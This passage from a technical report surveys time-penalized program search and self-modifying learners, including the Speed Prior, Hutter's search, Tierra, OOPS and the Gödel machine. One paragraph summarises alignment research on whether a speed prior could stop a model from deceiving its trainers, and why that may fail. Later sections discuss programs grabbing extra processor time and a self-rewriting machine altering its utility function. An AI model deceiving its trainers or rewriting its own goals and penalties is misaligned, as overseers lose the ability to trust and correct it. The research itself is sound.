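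The table leaves out the work of choosing the next step. Sun and colleagues note that this takes longer as the list grows, until the search spends almost all its time choosing rather than running programs. They offer an approximate version that keeps the overhead constant on average, but it works only when every step of a given program has the same penalty, so it can't be used with the third penalty in the table.

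### The Speed Prior

A predictor of data can use the same trade-off between length and time. Many programs may fit the data so far, and the predictor has to decide how much weight to give each. Solomonoff's method gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^−l regardless of its running time, and no program can compute the resulting predictions exactly. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the method gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, the Speed Prior, makes the total probability of all data that take longer than t steps to compute inversely proportional to t.

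*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes an algorithm that samples from this prior. The algorithm tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a program whose bits come from further tosses, and halves the limit each time the program reads a new bit.

Doubling the allowance halves its probability, but the expected running time is still infinite. An allowance of 2^i steps has probability 2^−i, so each possible value of i adds about one step to the average, and i has infinitely many possible values.

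The Speed Prior penalizes length more heavily than Kt does. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program the weight 2^(−2l)/t, so one extra bit lowers the weight as much as a fourfold increase in time. The 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps therefore gets more than ten times the weight of the 14-bit program that takes 50, although the longer program has the lower Kt. Filan and colleagues also define a variant with the weight 2^(−l)/t, which matches Kt and gives the longer program about 1.2 times the weight of the shorter.

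They prove that if a deterministic program produces the data in polynomial time, the number of prediction errors their variant makes grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. The original Speed Prior has the same guarantee, but they leave open how well it predicts random data.

The predictor itself can be very slow. Neither version can be computed in polynomial time, and the known methods take exponential time for the original and doubly exponential time for the variant. Both priors penalize the programs that might have produced the data, but not the predictor that compares them.

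Alignment researchers have considered whether a speed prior could prevent a model from deceiving its trainers. A deceptive model would have to work out what its trainers want as well as pursue its own goal, and a strong enough time penalty might rule out the extra computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents this argument and a rebuttal. When tasks are varied and models are large, a preference for short and fast programs may favour models that themselves search for solutions. If these models choose the simplest solution they can find, the time penalty no longer determines that solution, and the risk of deception may return.

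### Hutter's search

Marcus Hutter's search removes the factor of 2^l and extends to problems where answers are hard to check. It starts with a program that is known to be correct but may be slow, and looks for a faster one that computes the same function. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching through proofs instead of programs. A proof that two programs always give the same output removes the need to check each answer.

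Hutter runs three processes at the same time:

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some program p computes the right function within a time bound t_p, it adds p and the bound to a list.
- The second also gets 10% and calculates the bounds on the list for the current input, giving more time to shorter entries, as Universal Search does.
- The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, starting again each time.

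For any program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Once the second process has found the bound, the third finishes in the first round that is longer than t_p, which lasts at most 2t_p steps. Including the earlier rounds, the third process runs for at most 4t_p steps. It gets only 80% of the time, so the total is at most 5t_p. Giving it a larger share can reduce the factor to just above 4. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later told him the factor could come arbitrarily close to 1.

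The large constant remains, because c_p includes the time spent on proofs. If the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c_p is more than 10^302 steps. Hutter suggests that special proofs that are much faster to check might reduce the constants to their logarithms, here to about 1,000, but he calls the idea speculative. If the program runs on many inputs, the search can keep the proofs it has found, so it takes those c_p steps only once, but no realistic number of runs could make up for 10^302 steps.

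### A short program that finds long ones

Hutter's search avoids the conflict between speed and shortness in Blum's theorem by considering only programs with a correctness proof. Hutter attaches the search to the shortest program that provably computes a function, which adds only a fixed number of bits. The combined program is almost as short as possible under this restriction, and on large inputs it is nearly as fast as any program with a provable time bound that is quick to calculate.

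This is possible because the combined program finds the long, fast programs while it runs, rather than containing them from the start. A penalty on program length therefore counts only the search and the original program, however long the discovered programs are. To account for those, the designer would also have to penalize time or memory.

Hutter credits van Emde Boas with pointing out that the combined program is correct, but the proof system it uses cannot prove this. Such a proof would also establish that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A self-modifying program that accepts only rewrites proved correct in that system would therefore have to reject Hutter's search as a rewrite of itself.

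Universal Search also does not learn from earlier problems. Its bias stays the same after each solution, so a second problem that needs the same 50-bit program has the same slowdown factor of 2^50.

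## Self-modifying learners judged by the time they use, 1991 to 2004

Several systems built between 1991 and 2004 let earlier results affect which programs run next, which Universal Search does not do. They all keep or discard changes based partly on running time.

### Competing for time and memory in Tierra

In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. The programs in it do nothing but copy themselves. Ray wrote the first 80-instruction program, called the ancestor. It locates its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program, and the ancestor starts on another.

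The simulator introduces errors into the copies. *An Evolutionary Approach to Program Transformation and Synthesis* (Cho and Ray, 1995) gives the usual rate as one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Most rewrites in Tierra are therefore accidental rather than computed by a program. Later in a run, though, some programs copy so inaccurately that they move pieces of code from one program to another, and evolution can then continue without random errors.

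In Tierra, programs take turns on the processor, and once memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs to make room. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move forward in the deletion queue. Tierra has no score from which to subtract a time penalty, but a program that copies itself in fewer steps can leave more copies before the reaper deletes it.

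The shortest program to evolve has 22 instructions. The ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy, and the short program takes 146. At the ancestor's rate of about 10.5 steps per instruction, 22 instructions would take 231 steps, so most of the saving comes from the program being shorter and the rest from a faster method.

Other programs became faster by repeating part of their code, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. The ancestor's copying loop moves one instruction, updates a counter and two addresses, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. This takes 10 steps per instruction. At the end of some long runs, Cho and Ray found programs that do the moving and updating three times in each pass through the loop but check and jump only once. These programs take 18 steps to copy three instructions, or 6 each.

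Three of those 18 steps compensate for a separate adaptation that doubles the program's share of processor time. The loop would take 15 steps without that adaptation, but the doubled share lets the program finish 18 steps as quickly as it would finish 9 at the normal share. The program therefore gained more by getting extra time than it would have by using less. A penalty on time could fail in the same way if a rewrite could change how heavily the program's time is penalized.

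Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them read and run each other's code. This allowed the evolution of parasites that lack a copying routine and run a neighbour's instead. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported in 1992 that hosts immune to parasites also evolved, as did hyper-parasites that "steal energy", which in Tierra means processor time. If a designer penalized each program only for its own length, a parasite would score well for leaving out code it still uses.

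### Which sizes win

The outcome depends on how Tierra divides processor time. Ray could make a program's turn proportional to its length raised to a chosen power. With a power of 0, all turns are equally long, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. With a power of 1, which Cho and Ray call size-neutral, an instruction's chance of running does not depend on the size of its program. With a power above 1, longer programs get more time per instruction.

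The figures for the ancestor and the 22-instruction program show roughly where the advantage shifts from one to the other, if we consider only how fast each copies itself.

| Power | Length of the ancestor's turn, relative to the short program's | Faster copier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | short program, by a factor of 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.6 | short program, by a factor of 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | ancestor, by a factor of 1.2 |
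| 2 | 13.2 | ancestor, by a factor of 2.3 |

The two are equally fast at a power of about 1.35. The short program still has an advantage at the size-neutral setting because it takes fewer steps per instruction.

Much larger programs also appeared. According to Messenger, the largest had over 23,000 instructions, and the larger sizes soon died out. A program of 23,000 instructions and its copy would fill more than three-quarters of a 60,000-instruction memory.

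Competition makes individual programs smaller and faster, but it does not reduce the total time or memory that Tierra uses. Once the reaper starts, memory stays full, so more programs fill any space that shorter ones save.

### Keeping only changes that speed up reward

Nothing in Tierra measures whether a particular change was worth the time it took. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, described a learner that does. It receives rewards from its environment and keeps a change it has made to itself only while the reward per step since that change is higher than the reward per step since each earlier change. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, call this method the success-story algorithm.

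In its basic form, the learner has a table that gives the probability of every possible instruction at each position in its program, and it draws its next instruction at random using these probabilities. Some instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment, and others raise or lower probabilities in the table. Since the instructions that change the table also have probabilities in it, the learner can change how often it changes itself, and where.

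Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. It also records the time and the total reward so far. The clock starts when the learner first runs and is never reset. It counts the steps the learner takes to act, to change itself and to check earlier changes.

Let R(t) be the total reward by time t, and let t1, t2 and so on be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. After every check, the following holds:

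R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t1))/(t − t1) < (R(t) − R(t2))/(t − t2) < …

If the newest change breaks this pattern, the algorithm restores the old probabilities, then checks the next newest change in the same way.

Suppose a learner has earned 100 points in 1,000 steps, a lifetime rate of 0.1 points per step. It made change A 400 steps ago and has earned 50 points since, a rate of 0.125. It made change B 100 steps ago and has earned 12 points since, a rate of 0.12. The algorithm undoes B because B's rate is lower than A's, and keeps A because A's rate is higher than the lifetime rate.

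B's 100 steps include the time the learner took to compute the change. If that computation took 20 steps and the algorithm had not counted them, B's rate would have been 12 points in 80 steps, or 0.15, and the algorithm would have kept B.

This test works like a time penalty whose size depends on the learner's past results. At A's rate, 100 steps are worth 12.5 points, so B's net score is 12 − 0.125 × 100 = −0.5. In the score U = V − aT − bS, a designer has to choose a, the penalty per step. Here, a is the rate the learner has already reached, so it rises as the learner improves. Memory use is capped but not penalized; in the 1994 experiments, the learner had about 1,100 memory cells and a stack of up to 10,000 entries.

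The learner can postpone the test because the algorithm does not check a series of changes until the learner runs an instruction that ends the series. This lets two changes survive when they help only in combination. The delay still counts as time used, so postponing the test lowers the reward rate unless more reward arrives. Every instruction keeps a small minimum probability of being run, so the learner will eventually end the series.

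### Experiments with and without the test

In one of the 1994 experiments, the learner had to write numbers into 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 steps, it received a point for each variable that held its own number, and then all the variables were reset to zero. With self-modification switched off, it averaged 1.41 points out of 30, and about 1 of those points came from variable 0, which was correct without any action. With self-modification, it was averaging 10.5 points after 10 million steps and 23.7 after a billion. The billion steps took about half a day on a workstation of the time.

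The learner made 36,729 changes to its table in the first million steps and 9,045 in the second. At the end of the run, the stack held only 185 entries. After 109 million steps, the learner got 21 variables right for the first time. It did not beat that record for nearly 100 million more steps, then broke it four times within 18 million.

The comparison run made no changes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the test from the effect of the changes. A maze experiment in the 1997 paper does separate them. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran adaptive Levin search with and without the success-story algorithm. Adaptive Levin search is a version of Universal Search that raises the probabilities of the instructions in each program that succeeds. The programs had to steer an agent to goals in a maze. Over 40 rounds, the number of goals rose from four to seven, each farther from the start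 than the last.

Plain Universal Search took 27.8 million steps to find programs for all seven goals from scratch. In the first round with all seven goals, adaptive Levin search took 289,000 steps by itself and 230,000 with the success-story algorithm. Over all 40 rounds, it took 1.82 million steps by itself and 873,000 with the success-story algorithm. At the end, 996 changes remained in force without the algorithm and 63 with it.

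These results use the best learning rate (how far one success shifts the probabilities) for each version. Without the algorithm, high rates kept the search from reaching many of the goals, but with it, every rate tested worked.

Part of the gain came from undoing changes that had been useful earlier. Universal Search prefers short, fast programs, and the shortest program it found for the fifth goal ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and then turn right. The search then raised the probabilities of that program's instructions, which made jumps, the instructions that repeat earlier ones, less likely. This made the program for the sixth goal harder to find, because it ended with a jump. A slightly more complex program for the fifth goal also ended with a jump and would have been a better starting point. When too much time passed without new reward, the algorithm undid some of the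 changes, and jumps became more likely again.

In a third experiment, the learner had to compute five formulas of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)^8. It computed the last one almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about 10^17. Part of that gain came from the gradual move from easy to hard formulas, not from the algorithm. In a typical run, the learner soon raised the probability of changing its own table, then lowered it near the end, when it had little left to learn. About 200 of its roughly 500,000 changes survived.

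### Noise and changing rewards

Each check relies on a single stretch of experience, because the learner can't repeat the same steps without the change. In the example with A and B, the learner earned 38 points in the 300 steps between the two changes, or about 0.127 points per step. B passes if it earns at least 13 points in its 100 steps. Suppose the learner earns a point at each step with a fixed probability, independently of the other steps. If B raises that probability to 0.13, it still fails about 45% of the time. If B lowers it to 0.12, it passes about 42% of the time.

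A change that passes by luck still has to pass later checks, which use more data. But if the algorithm undoes a good change, the learner has to find it again. The algorithm could reduce this problem by waiting longer before each check, but bad changes would then stay in place longer.

A harmful change A can also survive because of a later change B. The reward since A includes everything the learner earned after B, so a very good B can raise the reward rate since A above the lifetime rate. The algorithm undoes changes from newest to oldest, so it cannot remove A and leave B in place. Schmidhuber acknowledges that useless changes can survive this way, and points out that the learner can still reverse them by making further changes.

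The algorithm does not distinguish a fall in reward caused by the learner from one caused by its environment. Suppose that after the algorithm has undone B, the environment gives no reward for 200 steps. A's rate falls to 50/600 and the lifetime rate to 100/1,200, both 0.083. A no longer has the higher rate, so the algorithm undoes it, although A may have had nothing to do with the missing reward. If rewards rise regardless of what the learner does, later starting points give higher rates, and the algorithm keeps even a useless change. It soon undoes every change if rewards fall steadily whatever the learner does.

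Schmidhuber argues that without more knowledge, the learner can do no better than keep whatever has given the best overall results. When the task changes, the algorithm tends to undo its newest modifications first and stop when the remaining ones are still worthwhile. It would undo all of them only if nothing from the old task helped with the new one.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Adaptive Levin search has a fixed rule for changing its probabilities, and raising some of them lowers others, so after solving one problem it may be slower on the next than if it had learned nothing. The success-story algorithm can undo such a change, but only after the learner has lost time to it. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002), Schmidhuber presented the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which avoids this problem. He published a longer account in 2004.

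OOPS freezes each program that solves a task, which means that it stores the program where no later program can alter it. Later programs can run the frozen code, or copy it elsewhere and edit the copy. For each new task, the search has these steps:

1. Set a time limit T of 2 steps.
2. Spend up to half of T on the most recent successful program and on longer programs that begin with it, testing them only on the new task.
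3. Spend up to half of T on fresh programs, testing them on every task so far.
4. If a program succeeds, freeze it. Otherwise, double T and go back to step 2.

A program in OOPS grows one instruction at a time, and only when running its existing instructions requires another. Step 2 can skip the old tasks because the frozen program already solves them without needing more instructions, so nothing added at its end would run on those tasks.

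Like Universal Search, OOPS allots each program time that depends on the program's probability. A program can also change the probabilities of its own later instructions, which changes how OOPS searches for the rest of that program. OOPS therefore searches for ways of searching as well as for solutions. A bad change has little effect on other programs because OOPS restores the old probabilities after testing the program.

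If a program with probability P solves the new task in k steps, a search given the right time limit in advance would take at most k/P steps. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most 8k/P steps, ignoring some overhead. It loses a factor of 2 by dividing its time between old and fresh programs, another by doubling the time limit T, and a third by resetting memory after each test. On real computers, he expects the total factor to be below 100.

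Frozen code can raise P considerably. If a solution needs 20 instructions but can get 15 of them by calling a frozen program, the search only has to find the other five and the call. If the frozen code doesn't help, the search is at most a small factor slower than one started from scratch.

### Reusing memory by backtracking

Universal Search can save memory by running programs one at a time, but it then reruns the first instructions that programs have in common. Within each round, OOPS avoids this by treating programs as branches of a tree, so that programs with the same first instructions share a branch until they differ.

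When an instruction changes a memory cell, OOPS saves the old value on a stack. If the program makes an error or uses up its time, OOPS restores the saved values and tries a different last instruction. After trying every possible last instruction, it goes back to the previous instruction and tries alternatives there.

If the beginning of a program takes 1,000 steps and any of 73 instructions could come next, rerunning the beginning for each one would take 73,000 steps. OOPS runs the beginning once, then resets only the cells that each continuation has changed. It needs memory for one program, its data and the saved values, however many programs it tests. Resetting a cell takes about as long as changing it, so backtracking at most doubles the running time.

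Backtracking works only if OOPS can undo everything a program does. It can reset a simulated robot arm, but a real arm may not return to exactly the same position.

### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short program can produce all those moves, because it can solve the puzzle for n disks by solving it twice for n − 1.

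Without training, OOPS could not solve the puzzle with more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on 30 easier tasks. In task k, the program had to write k ones followed by k twos, such as 111222 for k = 3, and to do the same for every smaller k.

OOPS solved the first task in less than a second with two instructions. It solved the next four by extending that program to 6, 11, 19 and then 26 instructions, which took at most about an hour in all. For the sixth task, it found a new five-instruction program after about 0.3 days. This program writes a one, calls itself to write the shorter string, and then writes a two. It works for every k, so the other 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds.

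Because its search was penalized mainly for time, OOPS kept adding special cases until finding another extension would have taken longer than finding the general 26-instruction program. Schmidhuber notes that the solutions to the first five tasks did not help OOPS find the general program.

OOPS was then tested on the Towers of Hanoi. It solved the one-disk puzzle within a millisecond, but needed more than a day to find a program that also handled two disks. About three days after the start of the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that worked for any number. By the end of the fourth day, it had solved all 30 puzzles. According to Schmidhuber, planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks, but they searched through moves instead of programs.

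The first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the five-instruction string program, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself. The other seven solve the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11. Without the first three, the other seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14, about 2,000 times lower. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at about 1,000 times, which cut the search from several years to a few days.

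The experiment took about 679 billion steps, 138 billion of them on the last 27 puzzles. The finished program takes 33 billion steps for 30 disks, and removing a disk roughly halves that number, so it needs roughly 66 billion for those 27 puzzles. Most of the other 72 billion or so probably went to the fresh programs in step 3, which OOPS no longer needed. OOPS can't determine whether the program it has found is the best one, so it keeps testing alternatives. Schmidhuber proves that this wastes at most three-quarters of the time after OOPS has found an optimal solver.

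### Frozen code and supplied instructions

OOPS never deletes frozen code. The 26-instruction string program stays in memory after the five-instruction one has replaced it, and OOPS penalizes neither memory use nor the length of frozen code. The success-story algorithm, by comparison, discards changes that stop being worthwhile.

As frozen code accumulates, useful parts become harder to find. A program has to compute the number or address of frozen code before calling it, and larger numbers generally take more instructions to compute. If 73 instructions are equally likely, each extra instruction makes the program 73 times less probable and the search for it about 73 times longer. Schmidhuber expects much of the later frozen code to deal with finding and editing the earlier code.

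The results also depend heavily on what the designer supplies. OOPS began the experiment with 73 instructions, five of them specific to the two kinds of task. One of these moved a disk from one peg to another. Schmidhuber numbered the pegs, supplied the number of disks, and raised the probabilities of several instructions he expected to be useful.

He also calculated that, with only the seven instructions needed to solve the puzzle, the solution would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^−6, about 13,000 times that of the ten-instruction program OOPS found after training. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training. A better choice of instructions could therefore have saved more time than the training did, although those seven alone would not be a general programming language.

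He also chose the training tasks. He picked the string problem as an example in which earlier learning would help, and its solution is recursive, like that of the Towers of Hanoi. The thousandfold speed-up therefore shows how much a well-chosen task can help, but not how often an ordinary series of tasks would. OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone.

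Even with ideal hardware, the search becomes impossible after a fairly small number of extra bits. Schmidhuber imagines a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of speed. In one minute, it might find a 200-bit addition to its existing code that takes 10^20 steps to run. Finding a 300-bit addition would take about 10^30 (2^100) times as long.

Like Universal Search, OOPS needs tasks whose solutions it can check quickly. A robot's total reward may take its whole working life to measure, which leaves no time to test a second program. For such cases, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which uses a version of OOPS to search for the proofs it needs.

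## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof, 2003 to 2013

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine in 2003 for tasks that leave no time for the trial runs OOPS depends on. The success-story algorithm can learn during a single lifetime, but it evaluates a change only by the reward that follows it. The Gödel machine uses a proof to evaluate a rewrite before making it, and checking a proof usually takes far less time than running the rewritten program and observing the results. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula about its own provability.

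### The parts of the machine

The initial program has two main parts. The solver interacts with the environment and earns rewards, and can use any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. It can rewrite the solver, itself, or both.

The searcher reasons from axioms of six kinds, which the designer writes into the initial program:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
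- Reward axioms give the computational cost of every instruction, the physical cost of every output, and the value of inputs such as a signal that a robot has hit an obstacle.
- Environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond. They can be very weak, for example that the responses follow some computable probability distribution.
- General axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
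- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's memory at the first step, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The searcher can extend a proof only with instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record an observation. None of these can add an invalid step, so the finished proof needs no separate check. Another instruction deletes theorems the searcher no longer needs, freeing storage for longer proofs.

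To record an observation, the machine reads part of its own memory and stores the contents as a theorem with a time label. It doesn't have to derive those contents from the axioms, because it has already carried out the computation that produced them. Reading takes time. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts reading at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about step 7,775,555.

### The target theorem

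The searcher also writes a candidate, a short program that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs the candidate only after it has proved a target theorem of the form

u(switch at step t) > u(do not switch at step t)

where u is the utility the machine can expect from step t onwards. If the machine does not switch, it continues with its present program, which includes searching for other rewrites. Step t has to lie in the future, because checking the theorem and preparing the switch take time. If the machine isn't ready by then, it does not switch.

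A candidate that passes may overwrite nearly everything, including the axioms and the utility function, but not the values that the hardware controls, such as the clock. To delete the penalty on its running time, a Gödel machine must first prove that the deletion raises utility as the old function measures it, with the penalty still in place. It therefore cannot gain just by removing the penalty, whereas programs in Tierra gained by doubling their share of processor time. It could replace the utility function with one that leads to the same actions and is quicker to evaluate, because the penalty on time would then count in favour of the replacement.

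Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine may adopt any rewrite that provably does not lower expected utility. If the utility function does not penalize memory use and the machine has memory to spare, this version would allow a rewrite that only adds useless code.

### Where time and storage enter

A typical utility function for the machine is the expected sum of its rewards from the present step to the end of its lifetime. This formula has no separate terms for time and memory. The designer can use the reward axioms to penalize each instruction, but even without such a penalty, a slow program has less time to earn rewards.

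Suppose the machine has 100,000 steps left and earns 5 points per run. At 1,000 steps per run, it will earn 500 points. A rewrite that takes 1,250 steps per run would reduce the total to 400, so it fails the test.

The Gödel machine limits memory but doesn't penalize its use unless the reward axioms include a storage penalty. A rewrite can't run if it doesn't fit in memory, and it may lower the expected reward if it leaves too little room for the solver's data. Without a storage penalty, using memory that would otherwise sit idle doesn't lower the expected reward.

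The designer's choice of reward also determines whether the machine loses reward with each step or only has to meet a deadline. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t if it finishes at step t. Finishing at step 200 instead of step 100 reduces the reward by 0.005, while a delay of 100 steps after the first million reduces it by about 10^−10. In another example, the machine must find a short round trip through all the points of a network. Its only reward comes at a deadline and depends on the best trip found by then, so it isn't penalized for steps before the deadline and gains nothing from steps after it.

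### The global optimality theorem

A machine that adopts the first improvement it can prove might seem likely to settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to rule this out. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the machine has proved the target theorem for a candidate.
2. Then switching to the candidate is worth more than not switching.
3. If the machine does not switch, its searcher keeps running. The value of not switching therefore includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later, less whatever the machine loses by waiting.
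4. So switching now is worth more than waiting for a later alternative.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but step 2 needs more. Consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof from false axioms may lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. Candidate A would raise this to 2 points but delete the searcher. If the machine waits, its searcher will find candidate B after 400 steps, and B earns 3 points per step. Switching to A gives 2,000 points, while waiting for B gives 400 + 600 × 3 = 2,200. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and the machine can't prove it from true axioms. If the search for B would take 600 steps, waiting would give only 1,800 points, so A would be better. If A left the searcher in place and B still arrived after 400 steps, the machine could use A and then switch to B, for a total of 400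 × 2 + 600 × 3 = 2,600.

"Optimal" is relative to the machine's current utility function, axioms and searcher. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what that searcher would go on to find. A far better rewrite does not affect the result if the searcher would reach it only after the machine's lifetime ends. A Gödel machine can therefore satisfy the theorem without being bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense, which requires that no other program do better on the same hardware.

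Before the machine changes its searcher, it has to prove that the change is worthwhile given everything the new searcher will do, including the rewrites it will make. Schmidhuber points out that this removes the need for separate levels for learning, learning to learn, and so on.

The machine only has to prove which of the two futures has the greater value. It does not have to calculate the values themselves, which would be extremely hard. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, and the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without predicting what the faster searcher will find.

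For the same reason, small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. In an example that uses the relaxed theorem, Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off at once, and it can leave the details for later.

### Universal Search on proofs

Schmidhuber applies Universal Search to proof techniques, his term for programs that write proofs. The machine could instead list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one, as Hutter's search does, but a long proof often has a regular structure that a short program can generate.

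As before, the time limit doubles each round, and each technique gets a share of it equal to its probability. The searcher undoes each technique's changes to working storage before trying the next.

Suppose the language has 16 equally likely instructions, and a technique of five instructions writes a 1,000-symbol proof in 1,000 steps. The technique has a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, so it finishes in the round with a limit of 2^30 steps. All rounds through that one take at most about 2.1 billion steps, or roughly twice that with the undoing. If proofs also use an alphabet of 16 symbols, a search in order of length would first have to go through more than 10^1,200 shorter strings.

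Proof techniques may read the machine's current memory and inputs, so the same technique can produce different proofs at different times. A technique that failed in one round may succeed in the next because new information has arrived. If the searcher is still in place after the first success, it can use OOPS to reuse earlier techniques.

The Gödel machine's initial searcher has the slowdown factor of Universal Search, which is about a million here. Universal Search and Hutter's search can never remove such factors because they cannot change their own search procedures. The Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher if it finds a proof that this is worthwhile, but the original searcher has to find that first proof at its original speed.

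### A speed-up with 40 runs left

The lookup table from the start of this report cuts each run from 1,000 steps to 10. Suppose the utility function subtracts 1 point per step and ignores memory, and finding the table and proving the target theorem takes 50,000 steps. If the machine has 40 runs left, the search and the faster runs take 50,000 + 400 = 50,400 steps. The old program would take 40,000 steps for the same 40 runs, so the search loses 10,400 points.

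The machine may search anyway, because the initial program searches by default and needs no proof to start. It finds a proof after 50,000 steps. If it switches then, the remaining runs take 400 steps instead of 40,000 plus any further searching, so the rewrite passes the test and is the right choice from that point on.

Schmidhuber's utility function counts the time spent on proofs, but the target theorem compares only the possible futures after switching or not switching. Future search steps lower the utility of not switching. No rewrite can recover the 50,000 steps already used, so they affect both sides of the inequality equally.

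The machine could avoid most of the loss only by proving early that it should stop searching. Turning off the searcher is a rewrite, so the machine can consider it. If the proof took 2,000 steps, the total would be 42,000 instead of 50,400.

Such a proof may be hard to find. The table would still be worthwhile if the searcher found it within 39,600 steps, so the machine would have to show that the searcher is unlikely to find this or some other useful rewrite soon enough. That requires predicting what a program will do, and Schmidhuber notes in another context that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output.

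### Useful rewrites without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some useful rewrites, even with unlimited time and memory. Schmidhuber compares this with Blum's speed-up theorem, which concerns functions for which every program has a faster alternative. The machine can adopt a faster program only if it can prove that the switch is worthwhile.

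Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, also compares the limit with Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given property of its input-output behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. He had argued earlier that the theorem matters little here because it concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. That helps in principle, but checking every possible event could still take longer than the machine's life.

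Schmidhuber's broader reply is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. This seems too strong, because engineers regularly adopt changes after testing them, without proof, and his own success-story algorithm learned by keeping unproved changes that worked.

### The expense of proofs

Some proofs may be easy to find, especially if the initial program wastes a lot of time. In Schmidhuber's example, the initial program is AIXI(t,l), an agent Hutter designed. Before acting, it examines every proof up to a chosen length L, which takes time proportional to L × 2^L. For L = 100, that is about 10^32 steps, even if the constant of proportionality is only one step. If the environment gives the most reward for pressing a lever repeatedly, then with suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon these preparations and start pressing.

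Standard analysis ignores the preparation time because it does not depend on the task, whereas a utility function that counts every step does not.

Proving how a rewrite will affect an ordinary program in an uncertain environment is harder. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, an article about a much later system, such proofs are nearly impossible in practice, and most current approaches rely on short-term benchmark results instead. Schmidhuber answered such doubts by arguing that important mathematical results, such as the four-colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated proof search. However, that theorem concerns a fixed mathematical object, while a Gödel machine has to reason about its own future rewards.

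### Wrong axioms and missing costs

A correct proof can justify a harmful rewrite if the axioms misdescribe the hardware. Suppose the 10 steps of the lookup-table version include two memory reads, and the axioms count every read as one step. If the table is so large that the computer has to keep it on a slower device, each read might take as long as 600 ordinary steps. A run would then take as long as 1,208 steps, which is 208 more than before the rewrite, even though the machine had proved that the rewrite would save 990.

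Observation doesn't necessarily correct an error in the axioms. If the machine records a fact that contradicts an axiom, its formal system becomes inconsistent, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The machine could then prove the target theorem for any candidate. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version whose axioms describe only how the hardware will probably behave, so a single surprising observation need not contradict them. He considers this perhaps the most realistic approach, because physical hardware makes errors.

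Omitting a penalty from the utility function is a different problem, because the proofs and the axioms about the world may all be correct. If the designer forgets to penalize memory use, a rewrite can fill all the idle memory to save a single step. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) warn that a Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program.

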